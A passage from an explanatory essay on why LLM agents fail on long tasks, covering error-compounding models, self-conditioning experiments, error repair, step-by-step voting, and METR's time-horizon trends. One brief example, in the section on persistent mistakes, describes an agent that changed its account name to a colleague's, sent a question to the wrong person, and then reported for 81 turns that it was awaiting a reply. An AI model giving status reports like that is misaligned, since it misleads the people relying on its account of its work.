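| Hazard within the task | Stopped after 1 hour | Stopped after 2 hours | Full 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 80% | 71% | 60% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 80% | 64% | 41% |
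| Rises (k = 2) | 80% | 41% | 3% |

With 100 runs of each version, the standard error of each success rate would be at most five percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish these cases on a single task, but researchers would need many tasks to learn what is typical. They would also need a way to grade unfinished work, and would have to decide whether an error the agent could still repair counts as a failure.

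A further comparison would test whether a long task behaves like a short one continued. Some agents would get instructions for only the first hour of a four-hour task, and others would get all the instructions but be graded after one hour. If the second group did worse, the task's length would be affecting them from the start. Researchers could also plant a known error partway through some runs and compare these with untouched runs of the same task. This would show how much an earlier mistake raises the risk of later ones and how often agents recover.

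## Errors that make later errors more likely

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues tested whether a mistake raises the risk of further mistakes by planting some in a model's record of its own work on their running-total task and seeing how well it continued. They also scored every turn, so they could observe how the error rate changed during a run, whereas Zhao had to infer the hazard from the results of whole tasks.

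### Planted errors in a running total

In the task, a model looks up a number for each word and adds it to a total. This requires no planning or outside knowledge, only what Sinha and colleagues call execution, which means carrying out a plan that someone else has supplied. They tested three of Google's Gemma3 models (4 to 27 billion parameters) and four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models (4 to 32 billion), and told them to answer without writing out any reasoning. The larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

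A turn counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the true total is 120, the model's total is 110 and the next number is 5, then 115 counts as correct. One mistake therefore doesn't automatically make later turns count as errors, but turn accuracy still fell as the runs went on.

This could happen because the context gets longer or because it contains more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even when every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was lower than on the first turn. They attribute this drop to the longer context, although the first turn is also unusually easy. As they increased the share of wrong answers, accuracy on turn 100 fell further, an effect they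 call self-conditioning.

Larger models handled long contexts better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but all three got worse as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a list of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Larger models are better at that, so there is little reason to expect size alone to eliminate self-conditioning.

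### What a visible mistake changes

How often Qwen3-32B got through 15 turns without a mistake depends only on how accurate it is when its history is correct. Until the first mistake, the history contains no mistakes for the model to imitate, so self-conditioning can't explain why perfect runs were so rare.

Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps at first. The table compares 100-step runs where the rate stays at 1% with runs where it rises to 5% after the first error.

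| Over 100 steps | Error rate stays at 1% | Error rate rises to 5% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with no errors | 37% | 37% |
| Runs with at most one error | 74% | 46% |
| Average number of errors per run | 1.0 | 2.5 |

If a single error ruins the task, the two models are equally good. Self-conditioning matters when a task can still succeed after a few errors, or when someone has to find and correct every error.

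Imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert, has a known worst case for this kind of damage. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010 that a learner with an average error rate of ε in the situations an expert gets into may make up to T²ε errors on average over T steps. The learner has at most a Tε chance of leaving the expert's path, but once it has left, it may get every remaining step wrong, because the expert never showed it what to do there. With an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps, the learner may average up to 10 errors per run, compared with 0.1 if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

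The bound is quadratic because it assumes no limit on how long the learner stays off the expert's path. If the learner always returned to that path within five steps, it would average at most about 0.5 errors per run. In either case, at least 90% of runs would contain no errors, so the bound concerns the number of errors rather than the chance of an error-free run.

### Models that reason before they answer

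Qwen3's thinking models, which write out their reasoning before each answer, did not self-condition. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning trains these models to reach correct answers, which may weaken the habit of continuing a pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model thinks about each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

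Gemma3, which is not a thinking model, still self-conditioned when asked to think step by step. Asking it to recheck the previous total before adding to it made it more accurate on early turns but used up its context sooner. Qwen3's thinking models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Hiding all but the most recent turns helped Gemma3-12B last longer. This removes old mistakes from view but also shortens the context, so the test doesn't show which change helped. The method also suits this task unusually well, because the latest total contains everything the model needs from earlier turns. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* tried a similar method on its own tasks, giving models the current state and only part of the history, and found that success then fell more steeply as tasks got longer.

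Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words at once and measured how many they could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add up no more than six. The next table gives the results for four models that could reason first. The last column is calculated from the product model.

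| Model (all from 2025) | Words added up at 80% success | Step error rate, if constant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones. Another limitation is that a language model could in principle learn to add a list of numbers all at once instead of step by step. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. The results were similar. Models that answered directly failed to multiply even two matrices, while reasoning let them handle much longer chains.

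### When the error rate rises with every step

The error rates in the last column would be wrong if later steps are riskier than earlier ones. Suppose the chance of an error at step i, given no errors so far, is 2ci, where c is a small constant. The risks of n steps then add up to about cn², so

$$P(\text{success}) \approx e^{-cn^2}$$

This is a Weibull curve with k = 2. In the next table, both agents complete half of all 100-step tasks.

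| Steps | Constant error rate (0.69%) | Error rate rising steadily to 1.4% at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93% | 99% |
| 50 | 71% | 84% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 6% |
| 300 | 12.5% | 0.2% |

The agent with the rising error rate is more reliable than the constant-rate agent on short tasks, but it almost always fails on long ones. Halving the error rate at every step doubles the constant-rate agent's 50% length, but multiplies the rising-rate agent's by only 1.4.

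Success on simple repetitive tasks does seem to fall this sharply. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, repeat one operation many times without using tools. The tasks were adding long numbers, multiplying strings of symbols from quantum mechanics, and replacing every letter in a string with the next letter of a short alphabet, so that ADBAA becomes BACBB. On the letter task with a 13-letter alphabet, Claude Sonnet 4's success rate fell to 50% when the string was 16 letters long, and GPT-5's did so at 167 letters.

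Hou and colleagues fitted 19 curves of success against length, one for each combination of model and task version, and a constant error rate fitted badly in every case. Success stayed high for short strings and then fell faster than an exponential. Four curves with this shape fitted about equally well, including one that combines a constant risk with a rising one:

$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-aN - bN^2}$$

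N is the length of the string, and a and b are constants. Mixing easy and hard problems can't produce such a drop, because it only flattens the average curve.

However, Hou and colleagues scored whole answers rather than single letters, so they didn't observe the hazard. The error rate may rise from one letter to the next, or it may be constant within each string but higher in longer ones. They also put ten problems in every prompt, so longer strings made the whole reply longer. Li and colleagues found that models reason less about each problem when a prompt contains more work, which may also have happened here.

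Gemini 2.5 Pro could multiply longer symbol strings when the work was split into parts, each with its own prompt. Splitting would make no difference if the error rate were constant. The model's 50% length rose from about 80 symbols to 136 with two parts and 155 with three. These increases, by factors of 1.7 and 1.9, are somewhat larger than the 1.4 and 1.7 that the n² formula predicts. For weaker models, splitting also introduces a new source of error. Even when Gemini 2.5 Flash got every part right, it made a mistake in combining them about a fifth of the time.

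Researchers disagree about the cause. Hou and colleagues borrow a model from the physics of magnets, in which the correctness of each position affects every other position. Their model produces a sharp drop only because they assume these influences don't weaken as the string grows, and they don't specify the mechanism. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small errors in attention, the mechanism a language model uses to draw on earlier text, accumulate until they cross a threshold. Their formula, which has two adjustable numbers, closely matched the accuracy of two Gemini 2.5 models and DeepSeek R1 on many repetitive tasks, but not all.

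Raju and Netrapalli present this as an alternative to an explanation they attribute to *Faith and Fate* (2023) by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, that language models cannot express functions composed of many operations. If small errors are the cause, a model may know the procedure and still fail to carry it out on long tasks. Raju and Netrapalli also reduced errors by changing the prompt, which is easier to explain if the model already had the ability.

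### Mistakes that persist and steps that get harder

Accuracy can also fall late in a run because the later steps are harder, or because an old mistake is still there. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) separated these causes by scoring several parts of each step. Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, worked through a ledger of 400 records, one at a time. It had to number each record, add two integers, and identify whether the record's code had already appeared. The test had 20 runs, and a repeat on a second machine gave similar results.

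The numbering was correct on all 8,000 steps. The risk of a first mistake in the sums and copied codes stayed between 0.37% and 0.49% per step. For recognizing repeated codes, the risk rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the run to 1.1% in the second.

Part of that rise came from the design of the test. Repeats after 150 or 300 records can occur only late in a run, and the model missed 28 of these 160 repeats. On repeats after 5 or 40 records, it did no worse in the second half than in the first. But it mistook new codes for old ones 39 times in the second half and once in the first. By the second half, there were many more old codes to confuse new ones with, and the context was longer. Serval's design can't separate these causes.

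Serval also planted a numbering error around step 100 by changing the model's own count in the history to one that was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high about 20 steps later. When a reminder of the correct count came before each new record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

This differs from self-conditioning because the model made no new mistakes. It kept adding one to the previous, wrong count, which Sinha and colleagues would score as a series of correct turns. In another version of the test, with irrelevant text before each record, the risk of a first counting error was about 0.7% per step, but 63% of all lines had the wrong count. Counting wrong lines instead of new mistakes would make the model seem about 90 times less reliable at counting than it was.

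### From artificial tasks to agents

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks. They read other researchers' notes on failed agent runs and judged that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based simulation), 33% in WebShop (online shopping) and 20% in GAIA resembled self-conditioning. In one of the shopping runs, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results.

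These percentages are much weaker evidence than the running-total experiment, because nobody altered the history to see whether the agent would do better. An agent may repeat a useless search because it can't come up with a better one, and it might do so even if it couldn't see its earlier attempts.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) comes closer to such an experiment. It measured how likely six small language models were to make a particular tool call before and after a transcript showed that call failing. All six became more likely to make exactly the same call. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they produced the failed call word for word on 19% of items, up from 0% before the failure. Most of the effect remained when a neutral message replaced the error message, so it came mainly from having the call in the transcript. The experiment tested only whether models repeat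 a failed call, not whether they make more mistakes of every kind, and larger models may behave differently.

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* includes a task in which agents follow a hidden chain of links, using a tool at each link to find the next. The paper claims that success declines "geometrically", meaning as pⁿ, but its results on this task don't fit that pattern well. The older model Qwen2.5-72B succeeded on 87% of chains with eight links but 13% of chains with 16, where a constant error rate would have given about 76%. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 67% to zero, where a constant rate would have given 45%.

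The rates are all multiples of 1/15, which suggests that each comes from only 15 runs, and one small model did better on 16 links than on four. The paper's forecasts for other benchmarks are even less reliable. It projects 42% success on eight-step tasks from an average step accuracy of 61%, but 0.61⁸ is only about 2%.

In real work, scoring each step separately can miss a persistent mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Each of those turns looks reasonable if you don't know that the question went to the wrong person.

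The same paper used a language model to trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. Half of the original faults occurred within the first 18% of the run. If the risk of failure rose steeply during a task, one would expect the first fault to come later. But agents often continue long after a fault, and the longer they continue, the earlier the first fault falls as a share of the run.

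## Errors that are caught, repaired or outvoted

An agent that keeps working long after a mistake has time to fix it. The best-known argument that language models can't handle long tasks omits this possibility.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the argument in a debate at New York University in March 2023, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, choosing each based on the ones before it. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), his slides for a Harvard lecture, LeCun draws all possible answers as a tree, of which the correct answers are a small part. If each token has probability e of leaving that part, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, as in the product model. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)", and he repeated the claim in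 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

The argument depends on what counts as a correct answer. If a correct answer can't contain any mistakes, e is the ordinary error rate, but many answers counted as incorrect are still useful because the model corrected its mistake a line later. If corrected mistakes are allowed, the model leaves the correct part of the tree only when it makes a mistake that nothing it writes afterwards could fix. There are hardly any such mistakes in plain text, since a model can nearly always write that it was wrong and start again, so the practical question is how often it does.

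Commenters on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* debated whether language models can recover from their own mistakes. One pointed out that models reasoning in writing sometimes reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the chance of being wrong can fall as the text gets longer. Another, Razied, defended LeCun, arguing that a model trained to imitate human text has few examples of people recovering from the kinds of mistakes it makes. For example, chess books don't say that a queen was captured when it wasn't, so a model that writes this continues as if it were true. The same thread includes a game in which GPT-4 played 24 legal moves, lost track of the board and then suggested three illegal moves.

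Razied limited his claim to systems trained purely by imitation. Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model works from its own earlier output, including its mistakes, and is rewarded for good results. Sinha and colleagues trace the idea of using reinforcement learning to teach language models error recovery to a 2015 paper. LeCun has also qualified his argument. As Sawtell-Rickson (2025) recounts in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that independence between errors was a strong assumption.

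### Errors that do no harm

Many wrong tokens need no repair, because a clumsy synonym doesn't change an answer. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, divide the n tokens of an answer into k key tokens, such as facts and logical turns, and the rest, which the model rarely gets wrong:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

How fast success falls depends on how the number of key tokens, k, grows with the length of the answer, n. Suppose the model gets 1% of key tokens wrong and no other errors matter. If 9% of tokens are key, success falls to 50% at about 770 tokens, compared with 69 if every token is key, but the decline is still exponential. If k is the square root of n, success falls to 50% at about 4,800 tokens, and the hazard falls as the answer gets longer, as in a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.5. If no answer ever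 needs more than 20 key tokens, success never drops below 82%.

Arbuzov and colleagues favour the slower declines, but their evidence doesn't establish them. In the main measurement they cite, about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If that share stays constant as text gets longer, the decline is exponential. They describe the slower growth of k as a hypothesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured k and both error rates together on one benchmark.

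### A model with repair

Miranda proposes replacing the product model with one that has two states, on track and off track. An agent on track leaves it with probability e at each step, and an agent off track returns with probability r. If it starts on track, the chance that it is on track after n steps is

$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}\,(1-e-r)^n$$

The second term soon vanishes, leaving r/(e + r). With e = 1% and r = 20%, the agent recovers from an error in five steps on average and is on track about 95% of the time, however long the task is.

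This is too optimistic if some errors are permanent. For example, if the agent can never repair 5% of its errors, the risk of a permanent error is 0.05% per step. That gives a half-life of about 1,390 steps instead of 69, ignoring the time the agent spends off track. The next table shows the chance of being on track at the end of a task.

| Steps | No repair | Every error repairable | 5% of errors permanent |
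|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 95% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | 95% | 59% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 95% | 0.8% |

If some errors are permanent, success still eventually falls exponentially with task length, as LeCun's formula predicts, but the rate of permanent errors sets how fast it falls. Cutting the share of errors that are permanent from 5% to 1% lengthens the half-life fivefold, as much as cutting the total error rate fivefold would.

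Miranda suggests fitting both models to success rates at different lengths, using systems that write proofs in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof. The post proposes this test without reporting results. LeCun's own remedy is to use models that score an answer as a whole instead of building it token by token. In a follow-up, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), Miranda argues that Lean's checker already does this for proofs by accepting or rejecting them. He therefore thinks the important comparison is between autoregressive models with and without a checker.

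### Voting on each step

Another way to remove errors is to have a model do each step several times and keep the most common answer. If each of three independent votes is wrong with probability e, the chance that at least two are wrong is 3e² − 2e³. For e = 1%, that is 0.03%, which raises the half-life from 69 steps to about 2,300, a 34-fold increase for three times the work. Five votes would raise it to about 70,000 steps.

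These gains require a vote at every step. On a 100-step task, voting at each step gives a 97% chance of success. Without voting, a single run succeeds 37% of the time, and the chance that at least two of three runs succeed is only 30%. Voting also lowers accuracy at any step where the model gives the same wrong answer more than half the time.

Independence between votes matters even more. The error rate could still be 1% while some errors have a cause that affects every vote in the same way, such as an ambiguous instruction.

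| Share of errors common to all votes | Half-life with three votes | Half-life with unlimited votes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,300 steps | no limit |
| 10% | 560 steps | 690 steps |
| 50% | 136 steps | 138 steps |
| All | 69 steps | 69 steps |

Shared errors limit voting just as permanent errors limit repair. If a tenth of the errors are shared, no number of votes can extend the half-life more than tenfold. Arbuzov and colleagues note that voting works better for reasoning than for recalling facts, because a model's reasoning errors vary between attempts, while a model that lacks a fact tends to fail the same way each time. They cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points from voting on grade-school maths problems. However, their formula for independent votes overstates the benefit, because it gives the chance that every vote is wrong rather than the chance that a majority is. For three votes that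 are each wrong 1% of the time, the chance that all are wrong is one in a million, and a majority is wrong about 300 times as often.

### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Elliot Meyerson and colleagues tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Earlier work had found that reasoning models writing out the whole solution usually succeed with up to five or six disks (at most 63 moves) and fail almost completely with more.

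Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each call received a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. The system kept asking for answers until one was ahead of every other by k votes. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case), the winner is right with probability

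$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

Around one in a thousand single answers was wrong. If the rate were exactly that, a lead of two votes would leave about one wrong move in a million and a 35% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of three would leave one wrong move in a billion and raise the chance to 99.9%. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

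This took at least 3.1 million calls. The cost per move rises only with the logarithm of the puzzle's length, because each extra vote by which the winning move must lead cuts the error rate about a thousandfold. In the paper's calculations, GPT-4.1 mini was the cheapest proprietary model for the whole task, although OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors and GPT-4.1 nano cost less per token. Asking for several moves per call would have cost far more, because two votes agree only if all their moves match, and the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

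Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues checked whether errors were independent by having the model answer the same 10,000 randomly chosen steps twice. No step went wrong both times. This is limited evidence of independence, because at an error rate of one in a thousand each set would contain only about ten errors. Even if each error had a one-in-ten chance of recurring, the test could easily have found no repeats.

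The full run revealed shared errors. If errors had been independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on one or two steps at most, but both were wrong much more often when Meyerson and colleagues included overlong and badly formatted answers. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, often because the model had got stuck in circular reasoning. The system therefore discarded overlong and badly formatted answers and sampled new ones, but one step still needed 18 rounds of voting.

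The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and divided the task into steps, and the current position contains almost all the information a model call needs. A short ordinary program could also solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues say they have shown only that their system can execute a known plan, and they leave open how many important problems people can divide into steps this small.

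### Why voting helped so little elsewhere

Sinha and colleagues had tried voting on their running-total task, with much less success. They had Gemma3-12B answer each turn several times without reasoning and took the majority answer, using as many tokens in total as reasoning once would have used. With voting, the model lasted only slightly longer. Letting it reason or using a larger model helped far more.

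Independent votes should have produced a large gain. A model that falls below 50% after five turns makes errors on about 13% of turns. Three independent votes would cut that to under 5%, and the model would then take about 15 turns to fall below 50%. A marginal gain therefore suggests that the samples mostly contained the same mistakes.

The two set-ups differ in ways that could explain this. All of Gemma3's votes on a turn followed the same conversation, so they shared a long context and any earlier mistakes in it, the condition under which self-conditioning occurs. Each call in the Towers of Hanoi experiment included only the current position and the previous move. GPT-4.1 mini could also write out its reasoning, while Gemma3 had to look up a number and add it in one go. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples will mostly repeat it. Neither paper varied these conditions one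 at a time, so their relative importance is unknown. Their effects could be separated by repeating the voting test on the running-total task with only the latest total in place of the full conversation, both with and without written reasoning.

### Computing a checksum by hand

In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) tested how far a model gets when nothing checks its work along the way. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had to compute MD5, a standard function that turns a text into a 128-bit checksum called a digest. The calculation has 64 rounds and takes 196 tool calls. The tools do the arithmetic, but the model has to call them in the right order, copy four large numbers from one call to the next, and rearrange them after each round.

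On the main provider, 34 runs produced a digest, and 21 of these (62%) were exactly right. In the product model, that corresponds to a fatal error in about one call in 400. Another 71 runs never produced a digest, because they looped, stopped early or were development runs that the researchers aborted. Counting these as failures would lower the success rate to 20%, but that is too harsh. Pai and Xian describe the counts as provisional.

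When a run produced a wrong digest, the tools had worked correctly. The model had usually given them a wrong number, most often after rearranging the four numbers incorrectly, or had skipped or repeated a call. The tools accept any number, and a wrong digest looks as random as a right one, so the model had no sign of an error, and r in the repair model was close to zero.

In a second version, another copy of the model did the arithmetic instead of the tools, with a majority vote over three samples for each operation. Voting removed nearly all the arithmetic errors, but most failures came from the model that carried numbers from call to call, which still worked without voting. Correcting every arithmetic error with a program didn't rescue runs in which that model had already miscopied a number.

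Voting on the copying as well might catch random slips, but not every failure was random. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47, and none of the successful runs did. If the model tends to skip the same rounds each time, most of the copies being voted on could have the same gap, and the vote would not correct it.

The model also needed its earlier reasoning in the context. When the software removed it, runs usually collapsed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Sinha and colleagues had suggested that removing earlier reasoning might protect Qwen3's thinking models from their old mistakes, so the effect of removing it may depend on the system.

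### When the mistake comes to light

How much repair costs depends on how soon an agent learns that something is wrong. Suppose an agent with 99% step accuracy has to complete 1,000 steps. A reliable check runs at fixed intervals, and after a failed check the agent redoes everything since the last one it passed. If retries are independent, the expected amount of work is:

| Check after every | Expected number of steps |
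|---|---|
| 1 step | 1,010 |
| 10 steps | 1,106 |
| 100 steps | 2,732 |
| 1,000 steps | about 23 million |

With frequent checks, errors add little work. If the only check comes at the end, the agent has to start again over 23,000 times on average, so the error rate matters almost as much as it does without repair. These figures are too low for agents that tend to fail the same task repeatedly, because their retries are not independent. Checks can also miss errors, and if they miss 5% of them, the agent has the half-life of about 1,390 steps calculated above.

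Formal proofs and much of programming are close to the top of this table. Lean rejects an invalid proof step immediately, a compiler reports many errors within seconds, and an agent fixing METR's oxDNA files can rerun the simulation after each change. But Lean can't check whether the theorem is the one the user meant, and a program can pass all its tests and still contain a bug.

Pai and Xian list bookkeeping, legal compliance and the reconciliation of records as work in which one miscopied value can corrupt the result without anyone noticing. Accountants use control totals to catch such errors, but a payment booked to the wrong customer leaves the total unchanged. In research, an error in preparing the data can similarly shift a result without making it look implausible.

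Feedback also has to come while the agent can still act on it. For steps that can't be undone, such as the early exchange in τ-bench, the check has to come before the action.

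## Why time horizons would grow exponentially, and when they would not

Step accuracy, repair and checks determine how long a task an agent can complete at a given moment. METR's best-known finding is that T50 has kept doubling at fairly regular intervals from one generation of agents to the next. The product model can account for this if errors also fall at a regular rate.

### From falling errors to doubling horizons

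In the product model, T50 is about 0.69/e steps. If the step error rate e halves every D months, then after t months

$$e(t) = e(0)\,2^{-t/D}, \qquad T_{50}(t) \approx \frac{0.69}{e(t)} = T_{50}(0)\,2^{\,t/D}$$

The horizon doubles each time the error rate halves. The constant 0.69 is ln 2, and choosing a different success threshold changes only that constant, so T80 and T99 double at the same intervals. On a task of fixed length, the success rate rises from 10% to 90% when the error rate falls by a factor of 22. That takes about four and a half doublings of the horizon, or two and a half years if each takes seven months.

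Ord made the same point about the hazard per human minute, and used it to explain why the two horizons METR reports grow equally fast. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for T50 and 204 days for T80. These similar doubling times are weak evidence for a constant hazard, because any success curve that moves along a logarithmic time axis without changing shape gives equal doubling times, including METR's own log-logistic curve.

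As part of their argument that AI progress isn't slowing, Sinha and colleagues worked out the step accuracy that steady doubling requires. With time t in doubling periods and a 50% length that starts at one step, it is

$$p(t) = 2^{-1/2^{t}}$$

| Doublings so far | Step accuracy | Gain from the latest doubling, in percentage points | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 13.4 | 4 |
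| 4 | 95.8% | 4.1 | 16 |
| 6 | 98.9% | 1.1 | 64 |
| 8 | 99.73% | 0.27 | 256 |
| 10 | 99.93% | 0.07 | 1,024 |

Sinha and colleagues call the calculation illustrative, since their own experiments contradict its assumptions of constant accuracy and no self-correction.

The accuracy gains in the table shrink only because accuracy can't exceed 100%. The error rate still halves every period. The argument shows that a flattening benchmark isn't evidence that task length is growing more slowly, but it doesn't explain why errors should keep halving.

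### How fast errors would have to fall

METR and others have estimated the doubling time of T50 over several periods. The last column converts each estimate into a fall in errors, assuming a constant hazard.

| Source | Period | Doubling time | Fall in errors per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025 | 2019–2025 | 207 days | 3.4-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
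| METR, January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

If the time horizon doubles every seven months, errors fall about 3.3-fold a year, and if it doubles every four months, they fall eightfold. Later readings are mostly close to four months. Dror Poleg's tracker, with data up to April 2026, puts METR's doubling time since 2023 at about 129 days. Newsroom America also gives four months, but attributes it to METR's original chart, which showed seven.

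The 89-day figure is the least certain. METR gives no confidence interval for it, and the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the older task suite, which would mean errors fell tenfold instead of 17-fold. Changing the tasks lowered the horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which the original suite had only 14 tasks.

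The measured growth rate also depends on estimates of how long tasks take humans. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, T50 doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Taken literally, these rates would mean that errors were falling 37-fold a year on SWE-bench Verified but only sixfold on METR's tasks, though both sets consist of software tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that SWE-bench's time estimates may be too low for its easier tasks. That would widen the measured gap in length between easy and hard tasks, making T50 appear to grow faster even if errors fell no faster.

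The conversion also changes if the hazard isn't constant. On a Weibull curve with shape parameter k, halving the risk at every point of a task multiplies T50 by 2^(1/k). For T50 to double every seven months, the risk must fall twofold a year if k = 0.6 and 11-fold a year if k = 2.

If difficulty hardly rises as tasks go from taking humans 2 minutes to taking them 30, as Nguyen and Fithian found, T50 should grow unusually fast through that range. METR's January estimates suggest that it grew more slowly there than it did later. T50 doubled about every six months between GPT-4 in March 2023 (3.5 minutes) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (60 minutes), then about every four months up to Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 (320 minutes). Each estimate is uncertain, but the nearly constant difficulty between 2 and 30 minutes doesn't seem to explain the recent speed-up.

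### Why errors might keep halving

Step errors would fall exponentially over time if they followed a power law in an input that grows exponentially. In the earlier formula e = aC⁻ᵇ, C was training compute. Here it stands for all effective inputs, including data and better methods. If these inputs grow tenfold a year, T50 doubles every seven months when b = 0.52 and every four months when b = 0.90.

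These exponents are much larger than those for predicting text. Under the Chinchilla scaling law, increasing both parameters and training text tenfold only about halves the excess loss, so b is about 0.3. If step errors fell at that rate, inputs would have to grow about 50-fold a year to double T50 every seven months, and 1,000-fold a year to double it every four months. So either effective inputs grow much faster than tenfold a year, or agents' errors fall much faster than errors in predicting text. The second is plausible because developers now train models directly on tasks that software can check. There is little direct evidence on the exponent for step errors. Sinha and colleagues found that larger models lasted longer on their running-total task, but did not derive a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes per family.

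Training compute alone doesn't explain the recent speed-up. According to *METR Time Horizons*, compute and time horizons both used to grow three- to fourfold a year, which would make b about 1. Horizon growth then rose to about tenfold a year while compute costs grew no faster than before. The post concludes that companies found methods for improving models that took only a fraction of total training compute, such as scaling up reinforcement learning.

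Growth in training data could also explain the trend. As in the bottleneck model, e is the share of requirements that the agent can't yet meet, and data on similar work shrinks that share. If e falls as a power law in the amount of data, and developers use exponentially more data each year, T50 grows exponentially. Similarly, manufacturing costs fall by a fixed percentage with each doubling of total output, so they fall steadily only while output keeps growing exponentially.

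This explanation predicts that time horizons will grow more slowly. Developers have used much of the suitable text on the internet, and generating practice problems in coding or mathematics takes compute, which can't grow tenfold a year for long. Suppose that T50 doubles every four months while inputs grow tenfold a year. If inputs grew only fourfold a year, the doubling time would be 6.6 months. If they grew 1.5-fold, roughly the pace of hardware improvement, it would be almost two years. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but said progress might speed up instead.

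Time horizons could also grow exponentially with steady effort. Suppose that developers fix the most common kinds of error before each release, and that each kind is 10% rarer than the one before it. Fixing seven kinds per release then cuts the remaining errors roughly in half every time. If the frequencies instead follow the power law in the quantization model, with α = 0.4, developers must have fixed 5.7 times as many kinds in total for each halving, so their effort would have to grow exponentially too.

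### Has growth slowed?

The first results of 2026 on METR's tasks showed no sign of a slowdown. In January, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best T50 would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 had reached a T50 of about 12 hours, two and a half months after a model with a T50 of about five. The confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the jump could be much smaller or larger than it looks. In November, METR's update again found exponential growth in some capabilities, according to Newsroom America.

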